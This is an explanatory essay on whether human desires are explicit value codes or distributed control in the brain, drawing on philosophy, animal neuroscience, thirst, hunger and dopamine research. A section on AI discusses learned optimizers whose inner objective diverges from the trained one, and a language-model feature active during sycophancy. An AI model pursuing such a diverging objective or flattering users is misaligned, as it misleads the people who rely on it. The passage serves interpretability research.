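# How human desires are realized in the brain: explicit value codes or distributed control

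## What is a desire, and what would it take to find one in the brain?

A desire is a state of wanting something to be so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who desires tea. On most theories, she wants a state of affairs and not a thing. She wants to drink some tea soon, so owning a cup that she never drank would not satisfy her desire. Nora tends to put the kettle on, finds the thought of tea pleasant, minds not having any, and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers have long argued over which of these effects make a state a desire. Neuroscientists have recorded signals in the brains of animals and people that rise and fall with how much they want something. It remains open whether a desire consists in such signals or in the way many brain systems together steer behavior.

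Desires differ from beliefs in what should change when they don't match the world. If Nora believes there is tea in the tin and the tin is empty, she should change her mind. If she wants there to be tea in it, the empty tin doesn't make her desire mistaken, and the remedy is to buy tea. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit, though Lauria and Deonna (2017), in the *Introduction* to a volume on desire, note that the term's exact meaning is still disputed.

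An intention involves more commitment than a desire. Nora can want tea and also want to stay in bed without having decided between them. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *Desire and Intention*, put desires at the beginning of deliberation and the intention at its end, one step from action, after the person has weighed the desires against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), forming an intention also closes the deliberation, so an intention is not just the strongest desire. A neural signal that appears only once an animal has settled on an option may therefore reflect the intention rather than the desire that came before it.

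Pleasure is harder to separate from desire, since people mostly want and enjoy the same things, but some evidence does separate them. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes experiments in which raising levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, made rats run more eagerly toward sweet food, but such manipulations did not reliably change the animals' signs of enjoying it.

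Desires may also be active or standing. A sleeping parent still wants her child to do well, although the desire is not currently producing any thought, feeling or action. Some philosophers deny that this is a desire and see only a disposition to form one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out against this view that standing desires help explain things, as when a new tin on the counter catches Nora's eye because she wanted all along to know what tea was available. Electrodes and scanners measure activity, so they mostly provide evidence about active desires. A standing desire presumably persists in something less active, such as the strengths of the connections between neurons.

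In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) sorts the main scientifically minded theories into three families. On the most widely held view, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. On the second, it is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be the case. On the third, it is to treat the thing as a reward, so that representing it drives the learning that shapes later behavior.

These theories concern what a desire does and leave open which physical state or process does it. The realizer of a mental state is the physical state or process in virtue of which someone has that mental state. The idea belongs to functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) explains as the doctrine that a state counts as a pain or a desire because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) gives the example of memory.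 Humans have memories in virtue of the hippocampus, bees in virtue of very different structures called mushroom bodies, and silicon chips might one day do the same job. Functionalism does not require a realizer to be small or in one place, so a single group of neurons or a dozen loosely connected systems might fill the role of a desire.

### Water or juice

Suppose Amelia comes in thirsty from a run, finds a glass of water and a glass of orange juice on the table, and drinks the juice. Thirst alone does not explain her choice, since water would have quenched it. The need for fluid also rarely determines how much anyone drinks. Anselme (2016) cites the finding that drinkers take more of a saccharin solution than of water, although saccharin has no nutritional value.

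On one account, activity in Amelia's brain represented how much the juice was worth to her at that moment, and other activity represented the worth of the water. Researchers call this quantity the option's value, or subjective value, and infer it from choices. Thirst raised both values, and sweetness raised the juice's further. The motor system moved her hand to the glass only after a comparison favored the larger value.

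Values of this kind can reflect uncertainty. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) defines the expected value of an offer as the probability of the outcome multiplied by the outcome's value. If juice is worth 1 and arrives half the time, the offer has an expected value of 0.5. Someone who chose by expected value would take a guaranteed glass of water worth 0.6 instead.

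The rival description contains no such numbers. Thirst made drinks of any kind more likely to catch Amelia's eye. The juice stood nearer, and years of breakfasts had strengthened the link between seeing that glass and reaching for it. Her brain began preparing two reaching movements at once, each suppressing the other, while a dentist's warning about sugar weighed slightly against reaching for the juice. The reach for the juice prevailed. She still wanted the juice more, but that is a fact about the whole arrangement, much as a crowd can drift toward an exit without anyone in it tracking where the crowd is going. On this account, Amelia's brain contains a policy, which is a rule or set of tendencies that determines what to do in each situation, with or without stored values behind it.

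Watching Amelia drink cannot show whether she compares values or follows a policy, because a suitable policy can produce all the same choices. Changing how much she wants the juice can show whether her action is goal-directed or habitual. An action is goal-directed if it depends on what the person expects it to bring about and on how much she wants that result now. A habit, in learning theory, is a response that a stimulus triggers regardless of the current value of its result. In a test called outcome devaluation, psychologists make the result less wanted, for instance by letting Amelia drink juice until she is sick of it, and then check whether she still does what used to get her juice. They withhold the juice during the check so that tasting it cannot teach her anything new. If she stops reaching, the juice's current value must have affected her action somehow, but the test does not show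 in what form.

### The parts of the brain that matter

| Region | Where it lies | Why it matters for desire |
|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) | Frontal lobe, above the eyes | Researchers have recorded many value signals there |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) | Lower middle part of the frontal lobe | In human brain scans, activity there often follows people's preferences |
| Lateral prefrontal cortex | Outer side of the frontal lobe | It helps to keep goals and rules in force |
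| Dorsal striatum | Upper part of the striatum, deep beneath the cortex | It contributes to selecting actions and forming habits |
| Hypothalamus | Base of the brain | Cells there monitor bodily states such as blood sugar and salt |
| Dopamine neurons | Midbrain, with fibers running to the striatum and cortex | Their activity affects learning from reward and the effort an animal makes |
| Premotor cortex | Frontal lobe, just in front of the primary motor cortex | Neurons there become active as a movement is in preparation |

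Some of the borders are not sharp. *Social ‘wanting’ dysfunction in autism*, for example, counts the part of the OFC nearest the midline as part of the vmPFC, and in much of the human literature the two names refer to overlapping areas.

A review of Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes his simple account of how several of these parts connect. OFC activity related to outside objects and hypothalamus activity related to the state of the body influence dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which broadcast a reward signal. In the striatum, this signal helps to select the current action and, more slowly, to build motor habits. The reviewer finds this well supported as a first approximation, but suspects that the signals actually run in loops between cortex and striatum rather than in a single line. Both descriptions of Amelia are compatible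 with this wiring, but they differ on whether activity anywhere along it stands for how much she wants the juice.

### What each method can show

Fine electrodes can record the firing of single neurons to the millisecond, showing what a neuron's activity correlates with. The usual method in people is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, and pools it over many thousands of cells. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* calls the relation between that signal and the underlying activity an unsolved question. Imaging can still identify regions worth studying more closely. In *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, people's ratings of how much they wanted an item tracked activity in the medial OFC and the neighboring medial prefrontal cortex, while their ratings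 of how much they liked it tracked activity in a more central part of the OFC. This fits the idea that wanting and liking have partly different realizers, but it does not show that the activity in either area caused anyone's choices.

That requires interfering with the brain or studying one that injury has already altered. Most human evidence from lesions (permanent damage) comes from strokes and head wounds. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) lists the drawbacks. Stroke damage follows the arteries and seldom stops at the border of a region. Patients differ in age and health, and they are often tested weeks or years later, when the brain may have reorganized. In animals the surgeon chooses the site, but removing tissue by suction can also cut fibers passing through it, so the deficit may come from regions the surgeon never touched. Injected toxins can spare those fibers. Even a clean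 result shows only that damage to a region is sufficient to impair an ability, according to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, and damage elsewhere might impair it too.

Researchers can also inactivate a brain area temporarily. An injection of muscimol, a drug that quiets neurons, takes full effect in 10 to 20 minutes and wears off after a few hours, so they can compare the same animal with and without the drug. Stimulation adds activity, using a weak electric current or, in neurons that carry an introduced gene, light. If stimulating supposed juice neurons made an animal choose juice more often, that would be strong evidence that their activity matters to the choice, although current can also spread along fibers to connected areas. In people, researchers can use magnetic stimulation through the skull, but Bell and Bultitude reported in 2018 that it reached only the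 upper and outer surfaces of the cortex, whereas the OFC lies on the underside and the vmPFC near the midline.

### Why correlation does not show use

A neuron that fires faster when Amelia looks at the juice might encode the juice's value to her, or it might respond to the color orange, her general excitement, or the movement she is about to make. Even a signal that matches her choices perfectly could be a by-product of a choice other neurons have already made.

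Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, showed that activity in a brain area can predict decisions well even when silencing that area has little measurable effect on them. Two macaque monkeys judged which way a pattern was moving and answered with an eye movement. The team recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to visual motion, and from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity ramps up as a decision seems to form. They measured how well each neuron's fluctuations predicted the monkey's answer when the stimulus stayed the same, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. MT neurons averaged 0.54 and LIP neurons 0.70. Yet silencing MT with the drug muscimol cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 percent, whereas silencing LIP cut it by 3.7 percent, which was statistically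 indistinguishable from no change. The drug had worked in LIP, because in a separate free-choice task the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often.

LIP may still play a part in such decisions. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced about one and a half times as much of LIP in four macaques and followed the effect trial by trial. In the first hundred trials, all four animals were biased against the target on the affected side. In most sessions the bias had nearly gone by 500 trials, although the silenced neurons were still silent, so other tissue had evidently taken over. Both experiments concern judgments about what the monkeys saw, not what they wanted, but the same caution applies to any value signal. Neither a strong correlation nor a failed attempt to disrupt behavior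 is enough to show whether the brain uses the signal.

Correlations are also easy to find. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, sampled 279 brain areas in 139 mice that turned a small wheel to earn water. They could tell from nearly every region whether the mouse had just received its reward, but they could not separate the reward from the licking that came with it. They could also read the speed of the wheel from 163 of the 201 regions they analyzed. Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, found that movement signals in mice differ in strength from area to area, so no single correction will remove them everywhere.

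Nearly all the evidence from single neurons comes from animals, because putting electrodes into a healthy person's brain would carry a risk with no medical benefit. The human recordings come mostly from patients whose doctors implant electrodes for treatment. Researchers studying higher cognition usually use macaques, because their brains are organized similarly to ours and they can learn demanding tasks. Much of the remaining evidence comes from rats and mice. In these experiments, a macaque has often made the same kind of choice thousands of times for drops of juice. Amelia's choice at the kitchen table is fairly similar to this, but her wish that her daughter finish school is much less so, and recordings from macaques cannot establish on their own that the same machinery serves both.

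## What does it mean for a goal or a value to be explicitly represented?

For years, Amelia has wanted her daughter to finish school. She pays for a tutor, checks the homework and has turned down a job in another city. To say that her desire is explicitly represented is to claim also that a state inside her stands for her daughter's finishing school, and that she does these things partly because of that state. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers have each defined explicit representation differently, and the same brain could meet one definition but not another.

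### Desires as inner sentences

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a demanding account of explicit representation. In his account, Amelia's desire is a token, a physical item in her brain that works like a sentence. It means that her daughter finishes school, its parts can recur in other thoughts about her daughter or about school, and it has effects of its own. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes the conditions Fodor set in 1987 for a psychological theory to count as including beliefs and desires. The theory must posit states that have a meaning we can evaluate (a belief can be true, a desire satisfied), that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalizations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

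Some artificial systems fit this picture almost literally. In 2023 Park and colleagues built a simulated town of characters run by a language model, each with a text file recording its memories and aims. One character's file included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The program fed that goal into the character's planning step, and the character invited other residents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such systems have desires in Fodor's sense, with English as their language of thought. Nobody has found written sentences in a brain, so the standard has to allow something other than sentences if it is to apply to brains.

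Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, set three conditions that do not mention sentences. They hold that everyday psychology treats beliefs and desires as functionally discrete, so that a person can gain, lose or act on one while the rest stay the same; as semantically interpretable, meaning that they are about something; and as causally active, meaning that they help to produce behavior and other thoughts. Suppose Alice goes to her office, where she could do either of two things she wants to do, send some e-mail or talk to her research assistant. We ordinarily assume there is a fact about which desire made her go. Perhaps it was only the wish to see her assistant, although the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day. That makes sense only if the two desires are distinct states.

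To show how a system could lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small artificial neural network to classify 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", as true or false. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network had clearly stored information, and it also correctly classified "Cats have legs", which was not in its training, as true. But every answer drew on many of the same connections, and each connection helped to store many sentences. A second network, trained on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", differed from the first in connections throughout the network, and no particular difference corresponded to the added sentence. They argued that it therefore makes no sense to ask whether the network's information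 about one sentence helped to produce its classification of another. If human memory works like this, they concluded, nothing in us corresponds to beliefs and desires as we ordinarily think of them. They took no position on whether it does.

They also conceded that their case would be weaker if such networks turned out to store propositions one by one in some hidden way. Later work on larger networks offers slight evidence that they do. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes experiments that located a middle layer that a language model relied on to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researchers adjusted that layer until the model answered "Rome", and the model also began advising people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower. But it did not supply the Eiffel Tower when given "Rome has a tower called", so the discreteness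 of stored propositions seems to be a matter of degree.

A program can have a tendency that it doesn't explicitly represent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett heard about a chess program like this. The designer of a rival program complained that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from the interaction of its other processes. A programmer who wanted to remove the tendency would have found no line to delete, and would probably have had to make changes that also affected the rest of the program's play.

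### Present but hard to use

Information can be written down without being explicit. The numeral 5 and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" refer to the same number, but a reader has to calculate to get 5 from the phrase. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh argued from cases like this that explicitness depends on how much work a system must do to extract the information. His 1990 criterion was that the system can extract it in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem. Explicitness then also depends on the reader, since someone who has memorized the powers of five gets 5 from the phrase without calculating. *Explicitness with psychological ground* takes a middle position, treating explicitness as a matter of degree but keeping a requirement on how the information is structured.

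Neuroscientists use "explicit" in nearly Kirsh's sense. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, write that encoding information is not enough, because the neurons that receive it must also be able to access it. Their example is the retina. When Amelia looks at the table, her retinas carry all the visual information she will use to tell the juice from the water, but no simple rule applied to her retinal cells would reliably separate the two, because the pattern of activity changes whenever the glass moves, turns or falls into shadow. *Object Recognition at Higher Regions of the Ventral Visual Stream*, drawing on earlier work, describes the signals that reach the visual cortex as nearly as tangled as the pixels of a picture. Later stages partly untangle them. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* reports that, in people, a simple readout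 of brain activity sorts images by concept accurately in some cortical regions and fails in others.

The usual yardstick for "simple" is a linear readout. A receiving neuron multiplies each incoming firing rate *f* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold *θ*:

*w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … > *θ*

Fusi and colleagues call this a conservative measure, because a single unit in an artificial network can do it.

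A linear readout can miss information that is present. Suppose two neurons are each either silent (0) or active (1), and Amelia wants juice exactly when one is active and the other silent. Anyone who knows this rule can tell from the two neurons whether she wants juice, but a linear readout cannot. It must respond when either neuron is active alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *θ*. It must not respond when both are silent, so *θ* cannot be negative. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is also greater than *θ*, and the readout wrongly responds when both are active. Adding a third neuron that fires only when both are active would solve the problem. This is one reason for the interest in mixed selectivity, in which single neurons respond to combinations of things. So even when a linear readout fails, the brain might still be able to use the information after another stage or two of processing.

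### The same demand on machines

AI researchers have a practical reason to care about inner goals, because they want to know what a trained system will pursue in situations that nobody has tried. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. The definition depends on the system's internal algorithm, not on its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching.

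We also can't always tell an agent's objective from its behavior alone. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to pursue doors or to pursue red things, and its behavior in training would not reveal which. The two objectives would lead it to different places in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Hubinger and colleagues use people as an example too. Evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, but the human brain stores a different objective, as a decision not to have children may show. They offer the comparison only as an analogy and say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have coherent objectives. Still, the comparison assumes that human brains store an objective, which is the point at issue for Amelia.

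Chalmers wants to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting that something is so. He argues that knowing which concepts are active is not enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing killing humans or not killing them, and even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. He proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals and judgments. He does not require these attitudes to take the form of inner sentences, and he counts even a thermostat as having a goal in a thin sense. In a neural network, he places active attitudes in the units' current activity and standing ones in the connection weights.

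Chalmers notes that many theories of what a state represents rely on what it correlates with, what it causes, or both. Researchers found both kinds of evidence in a network trained to play the board game Othello. They could read from its activity whether a given square held a black or a white piece, and when they changed the activity from the black pattern to the white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. Goals are harder to find this way because researchers need examples with known answers to train a probe (a program that reads information from a network's activity), and nobody has an independent list of what a system wants. Chalmers also discusses a feature in a language model that is active when the model is being sycophantic. The feature may mark only a way of behaving, since a system can flatter people without any concept of flattery. If so, sycophancy could be a tendency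 like the chess program's, even though researchers can detect it in the model's internal activity.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goal-related states in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe of the model's activity identified a cell's contents correctly 39.1 percent of the time, and a probe with an extra layer did so 75.7 percent of the time. The team also replaced some of this activity with activity from grids where the goal or the agent was in a different place. Replacing it in a single layer did not change the model's moves, but replacing it in all layers at once could. So the model had a rough map that the linear probe mostly missed, and it remains unclear whether the states the probes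 read guide its moves. Even a perfect map would show only where the model takes the goal square to be. That is closer to a belief than to a desire, because a system trying to avoid the square could use the same map.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a goal need not be fully encoded inside the agent that has it. A mouse searching for cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow, in which case its goal is cheese partly because of its surroundings. Different systems may also realize the same goal in different ways, as they do with memory. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that classifiers given the connection weights did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against inner goals, because a classifier can work on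 all the networks only if they store the task in the same form, and a single brain or machine could represent its goals explicitly in a form that no other shares.

Some philosophers think a system can have desires without any particular inner structure. On one view, a desire is a disposition to act. Interpretationists such as Dennett hold, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, that a system has desires if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well. On either view, the chess program could have a desire about its queen without containing a line about it. Even if one of these views is right, what is inside the system remains a factual question. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) calls it "largely an empirical matter" whether AI systems have stable inner states that work as beliefs, and the same is true of desires in brains.

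### Four tests

These versions of the standard together yield four tests.

| Test | A state passes if | How an experimenter can check |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | A state of its own carries the content | Make an animal want one thing more and see whether the signals for other things stay the same |
| Readable | A simple readout recovers the content | Fit a linear readout on some trials and use it to predict the others |
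| General | The same code holds across contexts | Fit the readout in one setting and apply it unchanged in another |
| Used | Changing the state changes behavior as its content predicts | Stimulate or silence the neurons and watch what the animal chooses |

Separability is the discreteness that Ramsey and colleagues describe, and readability comes from Kirsh and from the neuroscientists. Generality reflects Fodor's requirement that everyday generalizations apply to desires. If wanting juice at home and wanting juice in a café were unrelated states, a rule about what people do when they want juice would have no single state to apply to. Use is the causal role that Fodor, Ramsey and Hubinger all require. Each of the four tests already concerns some particular content, such as how much Amelia wants juice, so being about something is not a separate test. An explicit representation is an internal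 state that stands for something and passes these tests well enough, and how well it must pass them depends on how strict a standard one adopts.

A state can pass some of the tests and fail others:

- **Readable but not used for choice.** Some neurons fire in proportion to how much Amelia wants juice, but they affect only her salivary glands. Stimulating them makes her mouth water and leaves her no more likely to reach for the glass.
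- **Readable but not separable.** Some neurons fire faster the more she wants a drink of any kind. With only juice on the table, they predict how much she wants it, but nobody could use them to raise her desire for juice without also raising her desire for water.
- **Readable in each setting but not general.** Some neurons fire faster for better juice when the glass is on her left and slower when it is on her right. A readout fitted on the left gets everything on the right backward.
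- **Used but not readable.** In the pair of neurons described earlier, silencing the active one would end her desire for juice, yet no weighted sum of the two reveals whether she has it.

### Distributed across neurons or across systems

People often say that the brain's representations are distributed, and they can mean two quite different things. A value is distributed across neurons if the joint activity of many cells carries it and none of them carries it alone. Suppose two neurons fire at rates that depend on both *J*, the worth of the juice to Amelia, and *W*, the worth of the water:

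*f*₁ = 10 + *J* + *W*

*f*₂ = 10 + *J* − *W*

If the juice is worth 5 and the water 2, the two neurons fire 17 and 13 times a second. The rate of 17 alone doesn't determine either value, since juice worth 2 and water worth 5 would produce it too. But half the sum of the two rates, minus 10, is the value of the juice, and half their difference is the value of the water. Adding one spike a second to both neurons raises the juice's value to 6 and leaves the water's at 2. So both values can be read and changed separately, although neither neuron encodes just one of them.

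Critics of Ramsey and colleagues suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activity across a network's hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a network has only one such pattern at a time, whereas a person has many beliefs. In the example, though, one pattern carries two values at once. Ramsey and colleagues also objected that a pattern disappears when the activity stops, which counts against treating patterns as standing desires but not as active ones. Distribution across neurons therefore rules out only strict versions of the standard, which require a separate cell or place for each desire.

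A desire is distributed if several brain systems produce it together and no single place in the brain determines it. Suppose two houses both stay close to 70 degrees. One has a thermostat, and turning its dial down to 65 makes the house cooler. The other has thick walls, a stove that someone lights on cold mornings and a window that someone else opens when the air gets stuffy. Nothing in the second house stands for 70 degrees, and it has no dial to turn. If Amelia's desire for juice works like the second house, with thirst, attention, practiced movements and worry about sugar each pushing her one way or another, then no cell or pattern of cells stands for how much she wants it. This is a problem for every version of the standard, including the most lenient. Treating the state of her whole brain as the representation would not help, because that state also carries everything else she wants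 and believes, so it fails the test of separability.

Some of the contributing systems might still contain explicit representations. Members of a committee could each write down a score for a proposal and then argue until one side gave up, without anyone adding the scores. Similarly, one group of neurons might explicitly represent Amelia's thirst and another the sweetness of the juice, while nothing represented how much she wanted the juice overall. A value signal could therefore pass all four tests for its own content and still be only one contribution to what she wants.

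## How do bodily needs and dopamine make something wanted?

Amelia's thirst after her run begins in her blood. Sweat takes out more water than salt, so her blood becomes more concentrated. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review, describes how the brain detects and relays this change. Two small structures, the subfornical organ and the vascular organ of the lamina terminalis, lack the barrier that separates most brain tissue from the blood, and their neurons respond to how concentrated the blood is. The subfornical organ relays the signal to several regions, including the median preoptic nucleus, a cluster of cells in the hypothalamus.

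In *Thirst-associated preoptic neurons encode an aversive motivational drive* (2017), Allen, DeNardo and colleagues used light to activate the median preoptic neurons that dehydration normally switches on. The mice drank and also pressed a lever for water, a learned action, so these cells can do more than trigger a drinking reflex. According to *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*, the signal leaves the thirst-sensing structures by at least three parallel pathways, and separate pathways carry its effects on circulation and behavior.

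### Thirst across the mouse brain

Allen, Chen and colleagues, in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics* (2019), traced the effects of thirst across the brains of 21 mice. They kept the mice short of water and held their heads still in front of a spout. Licking produced water after one odor but not after another. The mice licked after nearly every water odor for about 226 trials a session, until they had drunk enough and stopped. The team then presented the same odors for about 78 more trials. They used thin probes to record 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions over 87 sessions. Each session used only one probe, so the brain-wide picture combines recordings made at different times.

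In a thirsty mouse, the water odor set off a wave of activity that began in olfactory regions within about 150 milliseconds and reached every recorded region within about 300, well before the first lick at around 860. In a sated mouse, the same odor caused only a brief response. Even before the odor arrived, 35 percent of the neurons had different background firing rates in the two states, some faster in thirst and some slower. A linear readout of this background activity could distinguish thirst from satiety in regions throughout the brain.

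Mice become sated late in a session, when they may also be tired, so these correlations might reflect something besides thirst. The team therefore used light to activate thirst-sensing cells in the subfornical organ of seven sated mice. The mice resumed licking for water and stopped when the light went off. Of the neurons whose firing had slowed as the mice became sated, 67 percent fired faster with the light on, and of those whose firing had sped up, 71 percent fired more slowly.

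The reversal was incomplete. Allen and colleagues fitted readouts to natural thirst and satiety, then applied them to the stimulated mice. Activity in the OFC, part of the insula and the secondary motor cortex resembled the thirsty state, but activity in the medial prefrontal and retrosplenial cortex still resembled the sated state. The mice worked for water anyway, so a mouse can act thirsty without the thirsty pattern appearing throughout its brain.

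In many regions, one readout of the thirst signal works for both natural and artificial thirst. It is less clear which parts of that signal the brain uses. The light changed the sensing cells and everything downstream together, so the experiment cannot show that the pattern in a given region, such as the OFC, made the mice lick. Water was also the only reward available, so some of the pattern may reflect a readiness to work for any reward.

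### Hunger that outlasts its signal

Hunger depends heavily on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, after a protein they make. They become more active as a mouse goes without food, and if researchers silence these neurons, the mouse stops eating and can starve, as *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* explains. But when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, the neurons become less active within seconds, often before the first bite, so it was puzzling how they could make the animal eat.

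*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2016) tested whether AgRP neuron activity that ends before food arrives is enough to make mice eat. The researchers used light to activate the neurons in well-fed mice with no food present, then switched the light off and offered food. After an hour of stimulation, the mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight. Even one minute of stimulation raised intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect leveled off at about 30 minutes of stimulation and was only modestly weaker when food was delayed by half an hour.

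The stimulated mice would also work for food. Seven had learned to press a lever for pellets, with each pellet requiring more presses than the last. After an hour of stimulation, they pressed that lever 223 times on average, and a lever that delivered nothing 28 times. Their wanting therefore persisted after the light had stopped activating the hunger cells, sustained by some longer-lasting change further along the circuit. Chen and colleagues could produce this lasting effect by stimulating the cells' fibers in any one of three target regions. By contrast, activating thirst cells in four mice made them drink heavily while the light was on, but an hour of stimulation beforehand had no effect on later drinking.

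Researchers disagree about how AgRP neurons, the brain's hunger cells, move an animal to eat. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015), mice avoided having these neurons activated, which suggests that hunger is unpleasant and that animals eat to end it. Chen and colleagues found that activating the neurons was positively reinforcing and concluded that it makes food more rewarding. Their mice also ate a lot after the stimulation had ended, which relief from discomfort cannot easily explain. Hunger may work both ways, with discomfort driving the animal to look for food and the food's added appeal keeping it eating.

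### Dopamine and the prediction error

A need also changes how an animal responds to things that predict food or water, and dopamine neurons are part of how this happens. The standard account of their brief bursts is that they report a prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets, *r*, and the reward it predicted, *V*. The error then corrects the prediction:

*V*(new) = *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*)

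Here *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose a hungry mouse hears a tone before getting food worth 1, but so far the mouse predicts only 0.4. The error is 0.6. If *α* is 0.5, the prediction rises by 0.3 to 0.7, and the error is only 0.3 the next time food follows the tone. If no food comes that time instead, the error is −0.7. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found responses of this kind in monkeys in the 1990s. Dopamine neurons fired in response to unexpected juice, shifted their response to the cue once the monkey had learned what it predicted, and paused when the juice didn't come.

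The dopamine burst when food arrives reflects a prediction error, which is the food's value minus the value the animal predicted, so it doesn't show how much the animal wants the food. Food worth 1 to a mouse that predicted 0.7 gives the same error as a crumb worth 0.3 that the mouse didn't expect. The burst at a cue for the food, such as a tone, comes closer, because if nothing predicted the tone, the error at that moment equals the new prediction of the food's value.

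The equation also leaves out need. If the mouse has just eaten, the tone should lose its appeal at once, but the stored prediction would fall only after more disappointing trials. *Reward Bases* proposes a model that learns a separate prediction for each kind of reward and weights each one by the animal's current needs. In the simplest version, the animal learns about every reward equally well whatever its state, but real animals don't seem to. Fish that first met a stimulus while hungry later chose it over an equally palatable alternative much more often than fish that first met it while sated.

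Part of how hunger and thirst affect dopamine is now known. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that activating AgRP neurons, which are hunger cells, amplifies dopamine responses to cues for food but not to cues for water. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, found that these cells do this by weakening the inhibition on dopamine neurons, but food is still needed to trigger dopamine release. Hungry animals also needed the dopamine signal during their encounters with food to keep eating. *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states* reports that thirst cells set the strength of a dopamine response to rehydration, and that rehydration can teach an animal which fluid to prefer, independently of the taste of drinking.

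### Wanting, liking and having a goal

The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that dopamine increases "wanting", the attraction of rewards and their cues, but not "liking", the pleasure they give. In 1989 they and a colleague reported on rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in parts of their brains. The rats no longer ate on their own, but when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, they made the same licking movements as healthy rats. Together with the finding that extra dopamine made rats more eager for sweet food, this shows that wanting can fall or rise without a matching change in liking.

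Eating until full normally reduces both the desire for food and the pleasure of eating it. Rolls (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity*, notes that food tastes pleasant to hungry people and neutral once they have eaten enough of it, and that many OFC neurons in monkeys stop responding to a food once the monkey has eaten enough of it. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, accordingly treats motivation and emotion as two stages of one process. Motivation occurs when an animal works for a reward it anticipates, and emotion occurs when the reward arrives or fails to arrive.

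Berridge and Robinson also distinguished the wanting that a cue triggers from desire for a goal. Amelia might plan to buy juice because she remembers it and expects to enjoy it, which requires her to represent the juice and its worth. Or she might pass a juice bar, smell oranges and feel a pull, even if she would say that she didn't want any. Wyvell and Berridge separated these in rats in 2000. The rats had learned to press a lever for sugar, and had separately learned that a cue predicted sugar. They received no sugar during the test. Amphetamine injected into the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives much dopamine, made the rats press more, but mainly while the cue was on. If the drug had raised the value they placed on sugar as a goal, they should have pressed more whether or not the cue was on.

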